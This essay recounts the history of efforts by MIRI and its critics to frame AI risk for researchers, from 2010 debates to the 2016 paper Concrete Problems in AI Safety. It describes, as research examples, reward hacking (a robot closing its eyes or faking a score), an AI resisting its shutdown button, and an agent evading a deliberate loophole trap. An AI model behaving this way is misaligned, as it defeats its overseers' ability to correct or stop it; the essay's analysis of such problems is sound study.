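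In 2011 the institute ended the fellowships in that form and turned to summer camps on reasoning. By 2012 it was helping to launch a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, to teach reasoning. Better reasoners might be more likely to accept the case about AI, and better at working on the problem if they did. The reviewer of the tax filings had started by pledging to pay for someone's place at a camp, hoping to produce "a rationalist who goes on to solve a problem".

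Karnofsky saw no good evidence that the staff had this skill to teach. He had enjoyed the Sequences but compared them to essays on the qualities of a good basketball player, which don't show that the writer can play. He wanted to see successful businesses, prestigious awards or clear innovations. Muehlhauser replied that psychologists had found rationality to be only a weak predictor of success, and he admitted that he and the rest of the staff had often overestimated their own rationality. His reply partly answers the objection but weakens the case for the camps, because if reasoning well does little for success in general, it is less clear why training in it should produce people who can solve an exceptionally hard problem.

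### Estimating what publicity was worth

Supporters also tried to estimate the benefits of publicity. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* estimated that spending $10 million on papers would persuade 30% of researchers and so cut the risk from 10% to 7%. It considered this an extraordinary bargain unless a mistake reduced the benefit at least a thousandfold. With the arithmetic corrected, a thousandfold reduction would still mean a cost of only about $48 per life saved.

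Commenters found several mistakes, nearly all of which made persuasion look too effective. The model picks the decisive researcher at random, but care takes time, so careless projects are more likely to finish first in a commercial or military race. In the model, a careful researcher also always succeeds. One commenter asked why, if safety were that easy, any group able to build such an AI wouldn't take precautions once it was making real progress. A defender of the model answered that being careful meant handing the project over to experts in Friendly AI, but someone would first have to train those experts. A participant also conceded that the 30% came from imagining researchers who believed safety was important, and that fewer would act on that belief. Yudkowsky, who thought that persuading academics gained only a little time, wrote that if concern were enough, he would put nearly all his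 effort into publicity and academia.

One commenter thought corrections like these could reduce the estimate at least a hundredfold. A hundredfold reduction would still leave about one life saved for every five dollars, because the model multiplies everything by seven billion people. A harmful side effect, however, could cancel the benefit entirely, and the model doesn't include one. Suppose no researcher is careful at the start. The papers persuade 30% of them to be careful, but also make AI seem more exciting, so the chance that somebody builds it rises from 10% to about 14.3%. The risk is then 0.7 × 14.3%, or 10%, the same as before the $10 million was spent.

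In 2013 a LessWrong contributor went much further, arguing that the institute, by then called MIRI, should make it a top priority to persuade large numbers of people with a short, non-technical document explaining the danger. More worried people would mean more donations. A new theorem would be only one result, but MIRI could spread a convincing explanation to a million people. Partial progress in mathematics might even do harm by bringing AI closer, whereas each extra person who understood the danger would be some gain. The contributor also thought persuasion was easier than building a safe AI, since it had taken only about twenty minutes of conversation. MIRI could test drafts on people such as a management consultant who had never read LessWrong, revise until the text stopped improving, and then ask every donor and reader to pass it on.

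One reply was that pamphlets work for causes such as wells in Africa but not for an idea this remote from ordinary experience. Someone pointed out that a short 1965 paragraph by the statistician I. J. Good, describing machines that design ever better machines, had been enough to persuade Muehlhauser. But Muehlhauser and the contributor may have been unusually ready to agree, and MIRI would have had to test the document on other people to find out whether it persuaded them.

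A researcher working on general AI objected that this was the wrong audience, because the people who might build a dangerous AI were following the debate and many were still unconvinced. Some had proposed their own safety designs, which the researcher complained MIRI hadn't engaged with. Other commenters feared overexposure. They thought Kurzweil had promoted the singularity so heavily that people no longer took him seriously, and that if Greenpeace took up the cause, the public might dismiss it as hostility to technology. A partly successful campaign could also do harm if people accepted the danger but concluded that nobody could avoid it. One commenter described an AI researcher who, as the commenter understood it, had done that and carried on with his research.

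*Brainstorming additional AI risk reduction ideas* was more selective. It suggested a scholarship to identify gifted school students, and approaches to funders of AI research, since grantmakers are fewer than researchers and have less invested in any particular project. Participants hesitated over hiring a famous AI researcher or organising a petition, because the headlines might draw in the general public. One observed that it isn't hard to convince people that a new technology is dangerous, but that whether this does more good than harm is a separate question. Another wanted a better example than the paperclip maker, and suggested giving an AI a task in a slightly sloppy toy world to see whether it escaped the intended limits. If it did, researchers could ask other developers how they would rule out the same behaviour in the real world.

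In 2012 Muehlhauser began *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series on strategy, with a list of unanswered questions. He asked how to attract funding and talent, how much it would help to raise the general standard of reasoning, which research problems were too dangerous to discuss, whether environmentalists could become allies, and whether there was such a thing as bad publicity.

A researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford, answered the list. The researcher said that anything that made the field look like one for cranks was bad publicity, and that the way to reach AI researchers was through conferences, publications and useful tools, "not solely nagging them all the time". The researcher also thought that getting people in general AI to admit there might be a safety problem was over 90% of the battle. Another participant disagreed, arguing that these people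 might stop worrying if they came to believe that simple guidelines, such as building an AI that only answers questions, would solve the problem. That could be worse, the participant said, than if they had never heard of it.

### Doubts about the messenger

Some of the institute's critics accepted much of its argument but doubted that it was the right organisation to make it. The LessWrong post *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) urged the staff to take public relations more seriously. One critic in that year's discussions was fairly sure that the institute's statements were driving away the people it most needed to interest. Participants argued about the claim that the institute's work was worth more to humanity than anybody else's. A defender asked what Yudkowsky was supposed to say when a prospective donor brought this up, and the critic replied that it is normal to reveal some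 things only if asked. A longer-term worry was that another false alarm, in a field that already had a history of them, could make it harder for anybody to raise the subject again.

The post's writer then made the same kind of mistake. In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, the writer admitted presenting the follow-up posts so badly that some of their intended readers stopped listening. A note added to the original post in 2014 still calls its concerns legitimate, but says the post relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the institute.

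In their 2011 conversation, Karnofsky told the staff he agreed that unfriendly AI could end humanity, but he wasn't convinced they were the right team to prevent it, since the people who seemed best able to judge mostly ignored them. He wanted to see something impressive, such as patents, publications or products. The staff said they were trying to publish more, but that patents and products were a problem because anything generally useful for building AI could help somebody build an unfriendly one. The institute had already left most of its technical work from 2005 to 2007 unpublished, partly for this reason. Karnofsky thought it could safely make something like speech recognition software. The institute's fear of spreading knowledge kept it from earning some of the credibility it needed to publicise the risk.

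The Singularity Institute did have some support. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days in the San Francisco area looking for a good rebuttal to its arguments, and he became a donor when he found none. In Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011) he defended the Summit as a place to spread the ideas. He also quoted Moshe Looks, an AI developer at Google, who had told other developers to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". By 2012 the latest edition of the leading AI textbook had several pages on AI risk and Friendly AI.

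### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, went much further, arguing that the institute's case for its work was wrong as well as poorly made, and that the work could make a catastrophe more likely.

Karnofsky imagined that the institute had built a superintelligence and had a formal argument that its goals were friendly, and that a hundred of the most intelligent and experienced people in the world had checked the argument. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute then switched the machine on. Cryptographers have had decades of practice and can try again after a failure, yet they often prove that a system is secure and later find an error in the proof or discover that they had defined security wrongly.

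Karnofsky thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. In simplified form, a tool calculates which action would best achieve some result and then shows people the calculation. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. Programmers can leave out that last step as long as they can separate it from the calculation. Karnofsky believed that nearly all existing software could run as a tool, and that a very intelligent tool could help people design a safe agent later. He thought the institute was steering people towards the more dangerous design by treating every advanced AI as an agent.

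Some people might build an agent anyway, to gain power before their rivals did, but Karnofsky replied that anyone that reckless would ignore ordinary caution and wouldn't apply a theory of Friendliness either. He thought security measures would do more to stop them than raising awareness would. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would be irrelevant or unimportant, because other technology would change the world first or because programmers would build in good behaviour as part of making a system intelligent.

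The critics of 2010 had worried that bad publicity would put people off a good cause. Karnofsky's argument implied that good publicity would be worse, because it would lead more people to adopt a dangerous approach, though he thought it far more likely that the institute's work would have no effect. He advised donors who cared about human extinction to put their money into a fund for future projects. He thought withholding money from the institute would do more for its mission than donating, if only because it would give the institute an incentive to improve.

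He also judged the organisation by the quality of its arguments. Raising awareness was one of its main goals, yet it had never stated its case clearly enough for him to tell how it would answer his objections. He suspected that when people rejected the case, the staff often blamed those people's poor reasoning instead of rechecking the argument. He was also bothered by a theft of $118,803 in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

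Karnofsky promised to read up to 50,000 words of official response. In the comments on *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser counted 13,940 words across three official replies. Muehlhauser accepted much of the criticism of the organisation. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he recalled phoning the institute's advisers when he took over and hearing from most that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. Yudkowsky said he had known that he couldn't run the organisation himself. He also said the board had expected to suffer for reporting the theft but reported it anyway, partly because it owed donors the truth.

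The institute conceded less about tools. Yudkowsky argued that the mathematics is hard to get right for any kind of AI and that calling it a tool doesn't make it much easier, though he allowed that there might be some difference in safety. A commenter added that people might follow a tool's complicated plan without understanding what it would do. Muehlhauser argued that even if the first six teams built only tools, incentives could lead the seventh to build an agent. Similarly, a system administrator reported usually letting a program act with as little human input as possible once its answers proved reliable, because that saved work. Karnofsky's distinction may be sound, but it gives little protection if people have good reasons to turn tools into agents.

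Muehlhauser also denied that the case depended on a sudden leap to superintelligence. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they won't necessarily do what people want, and that research now could improve the odds. He said the confusion was understandable, since the organisation called itself the Singularity Institute and Yudkowsky had spent a lot of time arguing that the leap would be sudden. A reader who rejected that prediction could therefore think the whole warning was wrong.

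He worried that explaining more might not help. Perhaps donors give because they feel warmly towards a charity, and every extra page of argument gives them more to disagree with. If so, it would be better to repeat a few simple points, but a commenter noted that this would be hypocritical for an institute trying to teach people to reason. Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014), in *Conversation on existential risk*, were still trying to work out what they disagreed about.

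### Whether movement-building feeds itself

Karnofsky had complained that the institute seemed to spend most of its time on things other than AI or the theory of Friendliness. Muehlhauser explained that a research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and enough clever, altruistic supporters to include some exceptional mathematicians. The institute had lacked both until very recently, so it had to build a movement first.

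Some donors feared that their money would only pay for more movement-building. One of them argued in the comments on *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* that Friendly AI is a hard problem, and that people who get stuck on it will naturally settle for recruiting others, who may get stuck and do the same. The movement could then gain readers and donors for years without getting closer to a solution, and everyone in it could honestly describe the work as preparation.

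The Visiting Fellows programme may have encouraged this. Commenters on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* disagreed about the programme's purpose. One said it was mostly meant to develop people for useful roles, including as replacements for the existing managers. Another, who knew its internal scoring system, said fellows earned points for conference papers and for "karma", the votes LessWrong readers give to posts they like, but none for improving the organisation. The only administrative work that counted was cleaning the house or giving people lifts. When this commenter offered to help run the institute, the staff said someone so competent would do better to start another business.

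Someone replied to the donor that persuasion counts as progress for an institute that wants to stop people from building something dangerous. The donor saw no evidence that anybody likely to build AI soon had changed course. Somebody mentioned Looks, whom Muehlhauser had described as a supporter and as head of Google's general AI team, although according to a later correction Google didn't really have such a team. Another participant thought it made more sense to look for younger people who had planned to go into AI research and had chosen something safer. There were probably quite a few, but the participant couldn't name any.

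Karnofsky thought that the breadth of the mission made this harder to judge. Donors can check whether an organisation has delivered a particular theory it promised. They can check much less when it promises to reduce the danger by whatever means work and is currently building a community, so they need stronger evidence that its people are exceptional. Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, asked him to describe an organisation that would meet this standard and to say how likely one was to appear within five or ten years if donors saved their money instead.

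Muehlhauser agreed with the donor that a list of open problems in Friendly AI would be closer to real progress, and said he had been lobbying for one since the institute hired him in September 2011. Yudkowsky planned to start writing it in August 2012. In October 2013, he said that describing the open problems was still one of his next tasks, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy*.

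## Which researchers to approach and in what terms, 2013 to 2016

The list of open problems came up at a meeting on 27 October 2013, which Karnofsky had called with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. He brought Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. The three visitors had often complained to one another about MIRI's strategy, and Karnofsky admitted that he didn't really know what it was. MIRI recorded the conversation and published an edited transcript.

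Everyone in the room wanted more people to work on the problem, but they disagreed about whom to approach and what to tell them. Yudkowsky thought nobody else was going to make AI friendly, so MIRI should find people who could map out the theoretical problems and pay them to do it. Muehlhauser had moved the institute from strategy to technical research at the start of 2013, partly because academics were more receptive to technical work. He still wanted the able people this research attracted to think about strategy, and was starting a reading group for some of them on a draft of Bostrom's next book.

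### Mathematicians or machine-learning researchers

Yudkowsky expected a dangerous AI to rewrite its own code many times, and an error in one rewrite could change its goal permanently. Suppose each rewrite has a one in a thousand chance of corrupting the goal, independently of the others. After a thousand rewrites, the chance that the goal is still intact is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. He therefore wanted something close to mathematical proof for the core of the system, where it modifies itself, but accepted probabilistic reasoning about the outside world. Mathematicians and logicians are the obvious people to ask for work on such proofs.

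Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. He thought logical methods were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI, and that statistical methods could be very robust. Yudkowsky answered that a statistical guarantee covers only the conditions it was made for. If a thousand balls drawn from a barrel are all white, the next one from that barrel probably will be too, but a system becoming superintelligent is like switching to a different barrel.

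He reused the example of smiling faces from his argument with Hibbard. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by making people happy. Its programmers watch it do this 10,000 times and conclude that its goal is human happiness. Once it can manufacture smiling faces, it does that instead, although its goal has not changed.

Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible. They argued that the world changes all the time, so an AI with such a brittle design would fail long before it became powerful. Yudkowsky replied that the AI in his example wasn't confused about anything. An AI that believes things fall upwards makes wrong predictions, and has to correct itself or stop working. But a bad goal doesn't cause wrong predictions, so nothing prompts the AI to correct it.

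They also disagreed about how early in an AI's design safety has to come in. Steinhardt described a trade-off in which persuading developers to build for safety from the beginning would leave researchers less technical work, while doing more technical work would let them add safety later with less persuasion. Yudkowsky didn't expect to be able to hand a set of results to a careless project that was about to finish. He thought the developers would have to care about safety from the start and saw no sign that they would, so he wanted his own team.

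Much of this depended on how future AI would work, and Yudkowsky was out of touch with the field in at least one important respect. When neural networks came up, he said, "They're still there but they lost, right?" Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky then distinguished the newer networks from the older kind, whose admirers he remembered as rather proud of not understanding them. If he believed that neural networks had lost, he had little reason to recruit the people working on them.

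### Whether academics would do useful work

Karnofsky thought the problem was far too hard for a team that Yudkowsky trained himself. He wanted Friendly AI to become a field like string theory, with many brilliant people working independently. Yudkowsky said he would be more enthusiastic if he could picture how everyone could learn to build a Friendly AI without anyone learning to build an unfriendly one five years earlier.

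He also doubted that academics would do good work even if they took up the subject. Computer security experts invent a system and then try to break it, but he had found that people who proposed designs for Friendly AI hardly ever tried to break their own. He had discarded about ten ideas before settling on the one in his 2001 book, which he now thought was also bad, and he complained that other people didn't even get that far.

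Karnofsky's simpler explanation was that people are careless about subjects they don't take seriously. Other fields had attracted silly remarks from outsiders until they gained some credibility, and then they attracted much better thinking. He thought academics mainly lacked "cause neutrality", the willingness to choose a problem because it is important. If something else, such as an interesting puzzle, brought them to Friendly AI, they would use the skills they already had. Yudkowsky thought they also lacked several other things, but he had trouble naming them.

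Amodei objected that the argument was circular, because all of Yudkowsky's evidence that he had a rare skill came from a subject that hardly anyone else had studied. Steinhardt thought it unfair to judge newcomers by their proposals during their first hundred hours, just as it would be unfair to judge Yudkowsky by how well he could program a machine-learning algorithm, which he had never practised. Steinhardt also suspected Yudkowsky of treating agreement with his own views as a sign of ability. Yudkowsky allowed that Benja Fallenstein, who had been working on the problem for many weeks, might be acquiring the skill. This fits Karnofsky's explanation fairly well, but Karnofsky pointed out that neither he nor Yudkowsky could test his theory at that time.

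### How much of a problem to solve first

Amodei thought MIRI could describe its problems in plain English, explain why they mattered and leave the rest to academics, who are trained to turn vague questions into exact ones. Yudkowsky thought MIRI would first have to solve 50% to 80% of a problem itself. According to MIRI's summary of the disagreements, he regarded people who could start from less as miracles and didn't count on meeting many. Steinhardt partly agreed with Yudkowsky on this. Not every academic would take on a partly solved problem that was easy to turn into a paper, but many would.

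MIRI's main example of a well-prepared problem was the Löbian obstacle. Roughly, a machine that relies on formal proof has trouble proving that it can trust a successor that reasons the same way. Yudkowsky valued this problem because it was exact enough for other people to work on. He had said several times that he wasn't claiming it was an important obstacle to AI. Steinhardt had heard him say this and still assumed that MIRI thought the problem was at least a small obstacle to Friendly AI. Yudkowsky was baffled that this was so hard to communicate, but the mistake is easy to understand, because people reasonably assume that an institute works on what it thinks is important.

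They then tried Amodei's method, more or less by accident. Yudkowsky asked for an AI that can modify itself but keeps its shutdown button. Steinhardt, who suspected that known techniques might already solve this, proposed a program that checks an input after every thousand or so instructions and stops if it reads a one. Yudkowsky said this missed the point. An AI whose goal is to stack red blocks as high as possible can't do that if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to put its hand in front of the button, or to build another machine without a button. He wanted an AI that reasons about consequences and still lets people press the button.

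Steinhardt thought he understood the problem only after a long exchange, and he then said that researchers should solve several other problems first. This supports Yudkowsky, since a talented computer scientist had turned the English description into an exact problem that was different from the intended one and easier. However, they cleared up the misunderstanding in a single conversation, and a written explanation could have included the objections.

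Steinhardt wrote a first version of the meeting summary, but Yudkowsky felt that it misrepresented him on several points, so they printed each man's own account of his position. They removed a couple of points because they couldn't agree on the wording.

### Szilard's letter and the danger of open work

Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was fairly easy to rally people behind a safety concern. Yudkowsky thought it was hard, and believed that a success like Leo Szilard's wouldn't happen any more. Szilard, the physicist who foresaw the nuclear chain reaction, won over a reluctant Enrico Fermi, then got Albert Einstein to send a letter in 1939 to President Roosevelt, who paid attention.

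The others offered recent examples. NASA took asteroids seriously, and even far-fetched worries about the Large Hadron Collider had received some attention. Amodei believed that DARPA, the American military research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology for safety reasons. He also said that the geneticist George Church had got $100 million from President Obama by writing to him, but conceded that the letter was not the only factor. Yudkowsky replied that some dangers are easier to understand than others. He ranked them, from easiest to hardest, as asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and AI, and thought governments could understand only the first three. Nanotechnology's advocates had failed to win over academics, and this had also influenced his strategy.

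Yudkowsky used Szilard as an example again in January 2014. In MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*, he guessed that Obama would never read a modern Einstein's letter. Karnofsky disagreed, arguing that a richer world has more institutions and more people with the freedom to think about strange problems. Yudkowsky said he would expect that too, but wanted to see evidence.

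MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a study by Katja Grace that checked this story. She found that the letter did alert Roosevelt and led him to create an advisory committee on uranium, but the committee doesn't seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American bomb programme. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* gives the more familiar version, in which the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project. If Grace is right, Yudkowsky's best example of a successful warning shows only that a warning can get a president's attention.

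The bomb is also an awkward model for a safety campaign, because the people Szilard alerted went on to build it. He feared that Germany would build one first, but according to *Are you really in a race?*, Germany decided against a comparable project in 1942, so belief in the race mainly hastened the danger. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviewed a report on how Szilard and other scientists then failed to influence decisions about using the bomb. Langosco accepted the milder conclusion that people who want influence need to understand the institutions involved, but wasn't fully convinced that they have to be the decision-makers.

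Grace's findings also bear on whether it was safe to work in the open. Muehlhauser thought the disagreement about this was more substantive than the one about whether to approach academics, which he was already doing. Yudkowsky estimated that only 10% of the work on Friendly AI concerned its goals, and that the other 90% was building an AI to an unusually rigorous standard. Publishing that 90% would help other people build AI. Karnofsky guessed that people become more careful and cooperative once they recognise a technology as dangerous, and suggested looking at historical cases.

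The Szilard case gives some support to each of them. He persuaded other physicists to withhold many sensitive results, which probably slowed the German project, though Germany was far behind for other reasons. But the secrecy largely ended when one French physicist, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, refused to suppress a paper, and Grace found that its publication prompted several powers to start weapons programmes. This is only one case, and Ord (2022) recommends treating the history of the bomb as an "account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land", which can suggest dangers but can't serve as a detailed guide.

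By 2015 MIRI mostly favoured publishing. Its new director, Nate Soares, counted published papers among measures of its success and planned to work more closely with mainstream academics. When a reader asked whether the work might help somebody build an unfriendly AI, he agreed that it might bring AI closer. He thought disaster was the default, so the work would mostly make some disasters happen sooner while also making a few successes possible. He preferred ten years that ended with well-understood systems to "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches". He also argued that it wouldn't have been speculative to start work on containing nuclear reactions in 1942, with the Manhattan Project under way, and he thought the same was true of AI safety when others were spending billions of dollars on making AI more capable.

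### Trustworthy autonomous systems

Steinhardt had given more detailed advice about framing in a conversation with Muehlhauser on 21 January 2014. According to MIRI's published paraphrase, he recommended starting with the harm that badly engineered software already does, and then pointing out that people increasingly rely on autonomous systems, so somebody needs to work out how to prevent unacceptable errors in them.

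MIRI's website started much further from Steinhardt's own views. One of the first things he saw there was the orthogonality thesis, which he didn't accept. He also didn't believe all of MIRI's claims about self-improving AI, but he thought the problem was really important. His own case supported his advice, because he was the kind of researcher MIRI wanted and its opening claims had given him reasons to disagree with it.

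Muehlhauser had already drafted something similar under the title "Trustworthy autonomous programs". Some people disliked it because they thought it would lead researchers to do work of little value. He had seen this happen at MIRI's workshops, where people who treated a question as an interesting logic puzzle, without asking how an AI would use the answer, could work all day on something very close to what MIRI cared about and produce nothing useful for Friendly AI. Nearly all the new progress had come from people who had the AI in mind.

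That is a serious objection to recruiting people with puzzles, which Muehlhauser himself had recommended. But the evidence was his own impression of a few workshops, and MIRI itself judged which results were useful. Steinhardt thought the trouble came partly from MIRI's choice of problems. He doubted that decision theory was relevant to AI safety, so he didn't know how to convince anyone else that it was. He thought people would more easily see the point of program synthesis, in which software writes other software to meet an exact specification.

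He also suggested a scale of problems, from the systems of 2014 to those of a few decades later, so that researchers could begin with the easier ones. Muehlhauser worried that the hardest problem was different in kind, because engineers can test a self-driving car, switch it off, adjust it and test it again, but may not be able to do that with an AI that is improving itself. Still, he saw one way the easier work might carry over. Programmers had formally verified a small operating-system kernel, seL4, and run unverified software on top of it. In a couple of decades they might verify the part of an AI that makes its main decisions, and leave vision and movement to whatever methods worked.

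Muehlhauser blamed inferential distance for much of his difficulty with researchers. Some told him that AI was 300 years away, but when he asked a few basic questions, he found that they had hardly thought about it. Steinhardt didn't think they needed to, because they would keep working on the next problem in front of them whether human-level AI was 30 or 100 years off. So he advised MIRI to show people a clear "next core difficulty" and, if possible, a way to measure progress on it, because academics tend to work on what they can evaluate. He added that Yudkowsky's writing had brought many people to LessWrong, but that sceptical researchers didn't necessarily want something exciting that promoted a particular view.

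### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

MIRI replaced the term "Friendly AI" with "aligned AI" later that year, at the suggestion of Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the textbook that had recently added pages on AI risk. In *When was the term AI alignment coined*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalls that Russell proposed the word "alignment" in 2014, before anyone was using it publicly. Drafts of MIRI's research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. Russell wrote of "value alignment", but MIRI left out "value" because it didn't want people to think that teaching an AI the right values was the whole problem.

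Russell's interest probably mattered more than the word. MIRI had been trying for years to get established AI researchers to take the danger seriously, and in 2015 Soares could name Russell, one of the most prominent of them, among the few people outside MIRI working directly on it.

The new name, "alignment", took several years to spread. *Resolved who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* traces it from Russell's essay of November 2014 to Yudkowsky in 2015 and Christiano in 2016, then to a newsletter and a research forum in 2018, and to Wikipedia in 2020. Unlike "friendly", "alignment" doesn't suggest affection, and researchers could put it in the title of a paper without embarrassment, though no one has measured how many researchers it attracted.

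The term "alignment" also spread without a single agreed definition. In late 2014 MIRI called a system aligned if it reliably pursued beneficial goals. By July 2016 it was using the word for a system aligned with the interests of its operators, so an AI that faithfully helped a tyrant would be aligned only in the later sense. Russell was mainly concerned with giving machines good goals, and Christiano with making them try to do what their users want. *Don't call it AI alignment* describes the term as useful for the technical side of the problem but notes the clash with Russell's and Christiano's meanings.

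### Five problems for a cleaning robot

In June 2016 Amodei, who had by then moved to Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, published a paper with Steinhardt, Chris Olah, Christiano and two others. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) closely follows the advice of January 2014. It is about "accidents", in which a designer has a task in mind but the system does something harmful and unexpected. They mention superintelligence mainly to set it aside, because they think such extreme scenarios are unnecessary and lead to speculative, imprecise discussions. Olah (2016) made the same point in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, his post announcing the paper on Google's research blog.

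The paper divides accidents into five problems and illustrates them with an office-cleaning robot. Its examples are modest, but several have the same structure as the older, more alarming ones.

A robot told only to clean quickly may knock over a vase in its way. The paperclip maker has the same fault, since its goal leaves out something people care about. Designers can't list every object the robot shouldn't break, so Amodei and colleagues consider a general penalty for changing the world. The simplest version penalises the difference between the room's present state and its state at the start, but that would also give the robot a reason to stop people from moving things. A better version compares the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, though doing nothing isn't harmless for a robot that is carrying a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues propose an experiment in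 which a simulated agent has to move a block through a room full of vases without being told to avoid them. The vases are in different places each time, so the agent can't just memorise a safe route.

The second problem is reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. If the robot earns a reward whenever it sees no mess, it may close its eyes. If its reward depends on how much bleach it uses, it may pour the bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues suspected that this was a deep and general problem, and cited a circuit that was supposed to evolve to keep time but instead became a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. Researchers could study the problem by trying to train simulated agents that don't distort their own perceptions even when they can. Less than three years earlier, Steinhardt and Amodei had called Yudkowsky's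 smiling faces implausible, although that example involved a very similar fault in a much more powerful machine.

Another difficulty is that good supervision takes a lot of time. People can't spend hours inspecting every office the robot cleans, so it has to learn from signs that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. The proposed test is to train an agent to play Atari games when it receives its true reward only a few times and otherwise has to rely on the on-screen score. In harder versions, the agent can alter the displayed score without earning any points. This is close to Steinhardt's 2013 prediction that people would need new ways to specify goals too complicated to write down by hand.

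The robot also has to explore safely. It should experiment with ways of mopping, but it shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical socket.

The last problem, distributional shift, is Yudkowsky's argument about the barrel, put in the ordinary language of machine learning. A system trains on one distribution of examples, p₀, and then has to work on another, p*. The robot may have learned in a factory to use harsh chemicals that would ruin an office. Amodei and colleagues want a system to do well on p* most of the time, and to detect when it is doing badly so it can ask for help or act cautiously. They suggest training a speech recogniser on standard recordings and then testing it on noisy or accented speech. Existing recognisers made many mistakes on such speech and were usually too confident about them, so researchers could measure whether a new method did better.

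This let researchers start work without accepting anything about superintelligence. A student could train an agent to avoid vases, compare it with other students' agents and publish the result. Amodei and colleagues also described many possible solutions and the objections to each. That was closer to what Yudkowsky had said academics would need than to Amodei's plan to describe a problem in English and leave the rest to academics.

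### What followed, and what critics missed

MIRI welcomed *Concrete Problems*, even though the paper described the institute's own work as more philosophical and not much concerned with modern machine learning. MIRI's newsletter, which the Future of Life Institute reposted, called the agenda "very promising". A month later MIRI published its own machine learning agenda. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced eight lines of research, including how to build a system that doesn't have too large an impact, and explained how they related to *Concrete Problems*. MIRI was now approaching the researchers Steinhardt had recommended, and its *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* explained the new agenda to a general audience.

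The paper became a standard reference. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, describe its list of problems as commonly cited. They also cite later work on related problems, including a 2017 set of simple test environments whose designers included Shane Legg of DeepMind. This is good evidence that the terms spread among researchers. It is weaker evidence of how many people changed what they worked on, and interest in AI was growing quickly anyway.

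Raji and Dobbe mainly argue that real accidents rarely look like the five problems. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software failed to identify her as she crossed the road, and the operator was looking at a phone. But Uber's managers could check on their operators and rarely did, and American investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Making a system interruptible, as Yudkowsky wanted, only helps if someone is ready to interrupt it. In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could override the car but had come to rely on it too much to react.

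They also object to the assumption that designers mean well but get the specification wrong, since a company may knowingly sell a product that harms other people. *Concrete Problems* mentions fairness, privacy and abuse, but only as related subjects that other researchers were studying. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider a much broader definition, under which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems counts as AI safety. They find that safety researchers often talk about their field in ways that don't fit this definition.

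People worried about superintelligence could complain of the opposite omission, because every experiment in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" assumes that researchers can watch a system fail, switch it off and try again. Muehlhauser thought they might be unable to do this with a self-improving AI. Amodei and colleagues recognised a version of this problem. They suggest leaving a deliberate loophole in a system's reward and stopping the system if it exploits it, but warn that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap and do something less obvious. A student introduced to the field through examples like a robot knocking over a vase might never think about such an agent.

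The new framing also made it harder to tell safety work from capabilities work. Amodei and colleagues wrote that solving these problems would help researchers build more useful AI. A speech recogniser that copes with unfamiliar accents, for example, is a better product. This was a good way to interest machine-learning researchers, but it let them take up the problems for commercial reasons and ignore the rest of the argument.

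### How the predictions of 2013 turned out

Yudkowsky was wrong about neural networks, and this weakened his case for relying on mathematicians. He was also too pessimistic about academics. When Steinhardt said he didn't know of anyone working on how an AI could learn what goals to have, Yudkowsky predicted that this would still be true in 30 years. By 2016 Russell's group at Berkeley was studying how a machine could learn a person's goals by working with them, and *Concrete Problems* cites two papers on how to keep a machine from resisting shutdown. Steinhardt had said companies would have their own reasons to work on specifying goals, and the later success of training on human preferences supports his claim. Yudkowsky could still reply that none of this had solved the problem he had in mind.

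Each side was partly right about how AI would develop. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a machine that answers questions in ordinary English was fairly plausible, while Yudkowsky thought one without goals of its own would take 50 years longer to build than Friendly AI. Language models were answering questions in ordinary English within ten years, though researchers still argue about whether they have goals. But Steinhardt also expected AI systems below human level to have little effect on the development of later ones, whereas programmers now use AI to write much of the code for its successors. Yudkowsky was right that developers would make their systems work first and try to understand them afterwards.

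He seems to have underestimated governments. In the summer of 2016 the White House asked the public for information on "safety and control issues for AI", among other questions. Officials were now considering a risk further down his list than engineered viruses, though asking about the danger isn't the same as acting on it.

Karnofsky's view of who would join proved more accurate. Capable researchers took up the subject when offered problems they recognised, without first having to accept Yudkowsky's whole view. But the field he hoped for didn't grow mainly in universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers concerned about existential risk built their own institutions outside academia, and points out that the breakthrough behind GPT, an early large language model, came from OpenAI in 2018, not a university. Three of the six people who wrote *Concrete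 Problems* already worked at Google and one at OpenAI. In January 2014 Steinhardt said that companies such as Google and Microsoft were paying for a growing share of computer science research, and that he didn't know how they decided what to fund.

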